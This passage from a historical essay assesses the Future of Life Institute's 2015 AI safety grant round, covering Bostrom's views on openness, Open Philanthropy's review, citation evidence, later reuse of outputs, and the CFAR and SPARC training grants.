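Openness could also make a race closer. Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival. It can adopt a safety measure that delays its system by six months and still finish first. Sharing its code and research might cut its lead to two months, and the same delay would then put it behind its rival. Bostrom worried that, in a close enough race, no developer that took time for safety could win.

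The main argument for openness is that secrecy could concentrate power by letting a small group control advanced AI. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Bostrom therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques and goals looked beneficial in both the short and long term, while sharing code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could make a race to develop AI more dangerous.

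The argument about races assumes that the leader would use its extra time for safety, but it might instead extend its lead or release products sooner. Bostrom's distinction is still useful because it splits a general dispute about openness into separate questions. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its 2018 charter, where it predicted that it would publish less research for safety and security reasons while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards. Commercial interests also favoured secrecy, so the similarity is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence.

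*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a later report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, acknowledges a grant from FLI but does not identify it. The centre's grant is the most likely source, because the report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, before FLI's second competition, and many of the authors worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. The report describes how AI could make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, for instance by writing a convincing fraudulent email for each victim. It also suggests that researchers should sometimes assess the risks before publishing.

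The centre did not last as a separate institution. Its Oxford work took place within the Future of Humanity Institute, where an AI governance group led by Allan Dafoe took up many of the same questions. That group left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe moved to DeepMind, and Brundage had already joined OpenAI.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024. According to the institute, the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, then decided in 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom left Oxford and set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit. Anders Sandberg, another senior researcher, joined the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. The Cambridge partner, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, stayed open after the Oxford institute closed.

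## Evidence on which outputs were used later

*Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2016, gives the first totals for the whole round. It counts 43 papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. These figures measure activity but don't show which work was used later, because every paper counts equally regardless of its influence.

The annual report also has a short note on each paper's value, but most describe what the work might lead to. One says logical induction "can revolutionize agent-modeling fields like economics and game theory", although its inventors did not expect anyone to run the algorithm.

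The workshop total is even harder to interpret. According to the same report, the grants funded 15 workshops, and grantees took part in more than 60 workshops and conferences. The event list on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) programme page includes TEDx talks and two panels at Davos. Two of Francesca Rossi's TEDx talks, and a talk by Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan, took place before FLI announced the grant winners. A July 2016 ethics workshop in New York is listed twice, once as an event the grants funded and once as an event Peter Asaro attended.

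### What followed the workshops

The best-documented workshop is "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held in June 2016 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Jacob Steinhardt, Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, Adrian Weller and two MIRI researchers organised it. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has worked well will keep working on new and possibly hostile inputs. Participants discussed attacks on training data, learning systems that take account of risk, and using a "red team" to try to make a system fail.

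A second workshop with the same name took place later that year at NIPS, another leading conference. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, it featured 29 papers. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller were again among the organisers. The second event shows that researchers were willing to write for such a meeting, though many might have published the same work elsewhere.

Attendance lists provide another kind of evidence. In 2016 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops, which more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. MIRI also held a separate workshop on formal verification that April. Several participants appear elsewhere in the history of this research:

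- Daniel Selsam attended the April workshop and later built Certigrad.
- Ryan Carey attended workshops on robustness and on specifying preferences, and published an objection to the off-switch game's approach the next year.
- Nisan Stiennon, then at Google, attended two workshops and later worked on OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries.
- Tom Everitt attended two workshops and co-wrote a survey of the field in 2018.

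The workshop attendees may have learned something useful or met future colleagues. But organisers tend to invite people who are already interested in a subject, so some attendees would probably have done the same work anyway. Stronger evidence would be a comparison with similar researchers who did not attend, or an author's own statement that an idea came from a workshop.

### Open Philanthropy's review

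The only assessment of the whole round by a funder other than FLI is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written when the projects had been running for a year and a half. It sorts many of them into groups:

| Projects | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
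| 6 on policy and strategy | Unlikely to have interested Open Philanthropy as direct grants; some might have happened anyway |
| 8 by people or groups in the effective altruism community | Somewhat likely to have gone ahead in a similar form without the round |
| 2 on training | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later funded both organisations itself |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. If the groups do not overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects.

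Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its $1,186,000 had achieved. About eight projects had been below the cut-off for funding when it decided to contribute. That number is plausible, because eight average-sized grants, excluding the $1.5 million policy centre, total about $1.16 million. Judging from their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might have been funded without the extra money, since FLI could have made other grants smaller.

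Open Philanthropy's involvement also affected which proposals the panel considered. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now Anthropic's chief executive, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round of judging. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy thought these four would probably have failed in the first round without Amodei's support.

The main worry, that some grantees would continue existing research and call it safety work, is hard to check. For example, a paper by Aijun Bai and Stuart Russell, which FLI lists under Russell's grant, makes planning programs more efficient by treating similar situations as one, so an agent can look further ahead. FLI's call for proposals excluded work whose goal was simply to make AI more capable, but Russell's proposal included studying how machines should cope with limited computing time. The paper therefore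 fits the project, even though faster planning would help a dangerous agent as much as a safe one.

Many of the three-year projects had budgets of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Grantees must often have relied on other funding, so FLI deserves only part of the credit for many of the papers.

The review also covered effects beyond the projects. Russell had persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language about safety in a call for proposals. The foundation had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter of January 2015, which came before the grants. Open Philanthropy also thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be related to the interest the round had created, but had no specific evidence of this.

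Open Philanthropy had relatively low confidence in its judgements of individual projects because it had not studied them in depth. It was also not a disinterested judge. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the assessments, had helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Steinhardt, whose ICML workshop the review praised, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

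The review's date is another limitation. Open Philanthropy published it two months before Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced their method for learning from human comparisons, and long before most of the later research that built on the round. The review also did not name most projects, to protect their reputations, so its assessments of them cannot be compared with their later results.

### Citations and reuse

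Citation counts would include that later research, but they are a poor way to compare such different outputs because large fields produce more papers and therefore more citations. Suppose a typical neural network paper has 40 citations after some years and a typical mathematical logic paper has 4. A logic paper with 40 citations, ten times the usual number, may have mattered more to its field than a neural network paper with 200, which is five times the usual number.

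Some citations may also be critical. The study that found influence functions unreliable in deep networks adds as much to the citation count for Koh and Liang's paper as a study that uses their method successfully. Use of the KeYmaera X software may not show up in citations of the grant's outputs, because users are likely to cite the 2015 conference paper that introduced it, which came too early to be an output of the grant. The logical induction paper has a long version and a short one, and FLI lists the long version under a different title, so a search for one title can miss citations of the others.

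*2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, which compares safety organisations, concentrates on papers partly because they are much easier to measure than outreach. It also says that interest in AI safety had grown greatly, but that it was hard to tell who deserved the credit.

A survey of the field is more informative than a citation count because it gives some idea of why a paper was cited. The *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which Everitt wrote with two colleagues at the Australian National University, describes logical induction as an impressive model of reasoners that do not know all the consequences of their beliefs. It reports the 2061 date from Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, and draws its list of problems from research agendas including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also lists interruptibility as a research topic at both DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, where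 the two inventors of safely interruptible agents worked.

These outputs were therefore well known to safety researchers within about two years. But the field was small, and its members knew one another. Everitt had attended two of the 2016 workshops, and two of the 2015 grantees, Kaj Sotala and Ramana Kumar, commented on the review.

More recent papers are better evidence of lasting use, especially when their authors had no part in the original work. The table gives an example of later use for each of nine outputs of different kinds.

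| Output | Later use | Connection with the original team |
|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth theorem | Reworked in detail in 2025 | Two shared authors |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Basis for a Minecraft building assistant in 2025 | Two shared authors |
| Off-switch game | Extended in 2024 to people with incomplete information | One shared author |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Source of problems for the 2018 survey | Different authors |
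| Influence functions | Extended in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters | Different authors |
| KeYmaera X | Checked proofs written by GPT-5 in 2026 | Platzer took part |
| Kidney exchange study | Followed in 2024 by tests of whether people's answers are stable | Same Duke team |
| Survey of AI researchers | Repeated several times, most widely in 2023 | Grace led the 2023 survey |
| Dataset of weapons | Offered for download by Stop Killer Robots | Separate organisation |

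In six of the nine cases, members of the original team continued the work. This is a form of use, and often a productive one, but it does not show that anyone else found the work persuasive. Influence functions are the clearest case of independent reuse, since several groups unconnected to Koh and Liang have adapted the method. Distributing a dataset is much weaker evidence of later use than a new analysis of it would be.

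### Projects with few published results

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist at the University of Colorado, received $98,400 to study the safety of AI with motivational systems like the human brain's. Herd argued that engineers might well copy these systems because scientists already understand them fairly well. He also argued that brains work very differently from the machines assumed in most safety research, which maximise a fixed goal.

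The project dealt with two ways such a machine could change as it learns: motivational drift, in which its goals change, and representational drift, in which its concepts change. Representational drift can alter the machine's behaviour even if its goals stay the same. For example, a robot whose goal is to please people might gradually widen its concept of a person to include recorded voices, and then spend its time trying to please a loudspeaker.

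Herd planned to study both with a neural network model in a very simple environment. The first-year report in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research* describes only theoretical discussions with a collaborator, David Jilk, with the computational work planned for the next two years. The institute's annual lists contain no paper from the project.

The grant probably contributed to research that Jilk published, but Jilk does not say which papers it paid for. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* mentions one project funded through FLI and lists several papers, including two that Jilk wrote with Herd and other colleagues. One, from 2019, is called "Goal Change in Intelligent Agents", which is close to the subject of motivational drift. The other, from 2017, argues that people can reasonably use their understanding of human behaviour to predict a brain-like machine,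 but not other kinds of AI. It suggests that basic social drives might help such a machine become both intelligent and friendly to people. Its acknowledgement thanks only three anonymous referees.

*AI Researcher Adrian Weller* (Kumar, 2016) lists two workshops but no papers from Weller's one-year project on AI agents that police other AI agents. FLI's annual lists include no papers from the project either, and a web search for the project's title found none, though such a search could easily miss a paper with a different title.

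### The two training grants

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches people to reason better, received $111,757. Its director, Anna Salamon, proposed a 2016 workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, because even very intelligent people have biases that could distort their judgement about AI's risks. CFAR planned to stay in touch with the students afterwards. Kumar (2016) describes this plan in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* but reports no results.

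CFAR's 2017 impact report evaluates its AI programmes. One of these, for machine learning researchers, resembles the proposal, but it is unclear whether FLI paid for it. CFAR estimated how much its training had increased each person's expected impact on the world, on a scale from 0.1 (a small increase) to 10 (a very large one). By this measure, its AI programmes were about 3.3 times as effective as its ordinary workshops.

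That comparison is weak evidence. One very large increase counts as much as 100 small ones, so a few people could account for most of the difference. People already involved in effective altruism or the related rationality community also tended to report larger increases. If the AI programmes admitted more of them, those programmes would look better even if the teaching was the same.

SPARC, a two-week summer programme for pupils who are exceptionally good at mathematics, received $88,050. Christiano, Steinhardt, Salamon, Andrew Critch and Yan Zhang founded it in 2012. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* that it took 30 to 35 pupils each summer. In 2016 and 2017 it offered more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and large-scale risks. Michael Webb, the economist with a 2015 grant, taught one on the long-term effects of AI and automation.

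Some former SPARC pupils founded a company that made spreadsheets for finance, and SPARC inspired a European programme with an explicit focus on AI risk. The programme is more relevant to AI safety than the company, but both are hard to credit to FLI because SPARC had already run for several summers before the grant. Zhang, SPARC's director, said of the groups its pupils were forming that "we don't quite know what they'll become".

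Kumar's page also lists a paper under the grant for SPARC, a summer school. The paper presents Steinhardt and Liang's method for estimating errors without knowing the right answers. FLI's annual report credits it to Liang's research grant, which is much more plausible. The page seems to have listed Steinhardt's work regardless of which grant funded it, so counting papers by investigator would credit the SPARC grant with a paper it probably didn't fund.

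SPARC was already running when FLI helped pay for it, and it soon had a larger funder. Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 for 2016 and 2017, more than three times FLI's award, because it thought highly of several instructors and of the programme as a whole. It continued to support SPARC for years, and its *SPARC* page lists an "exit grant" of $180,000 in August 2024.
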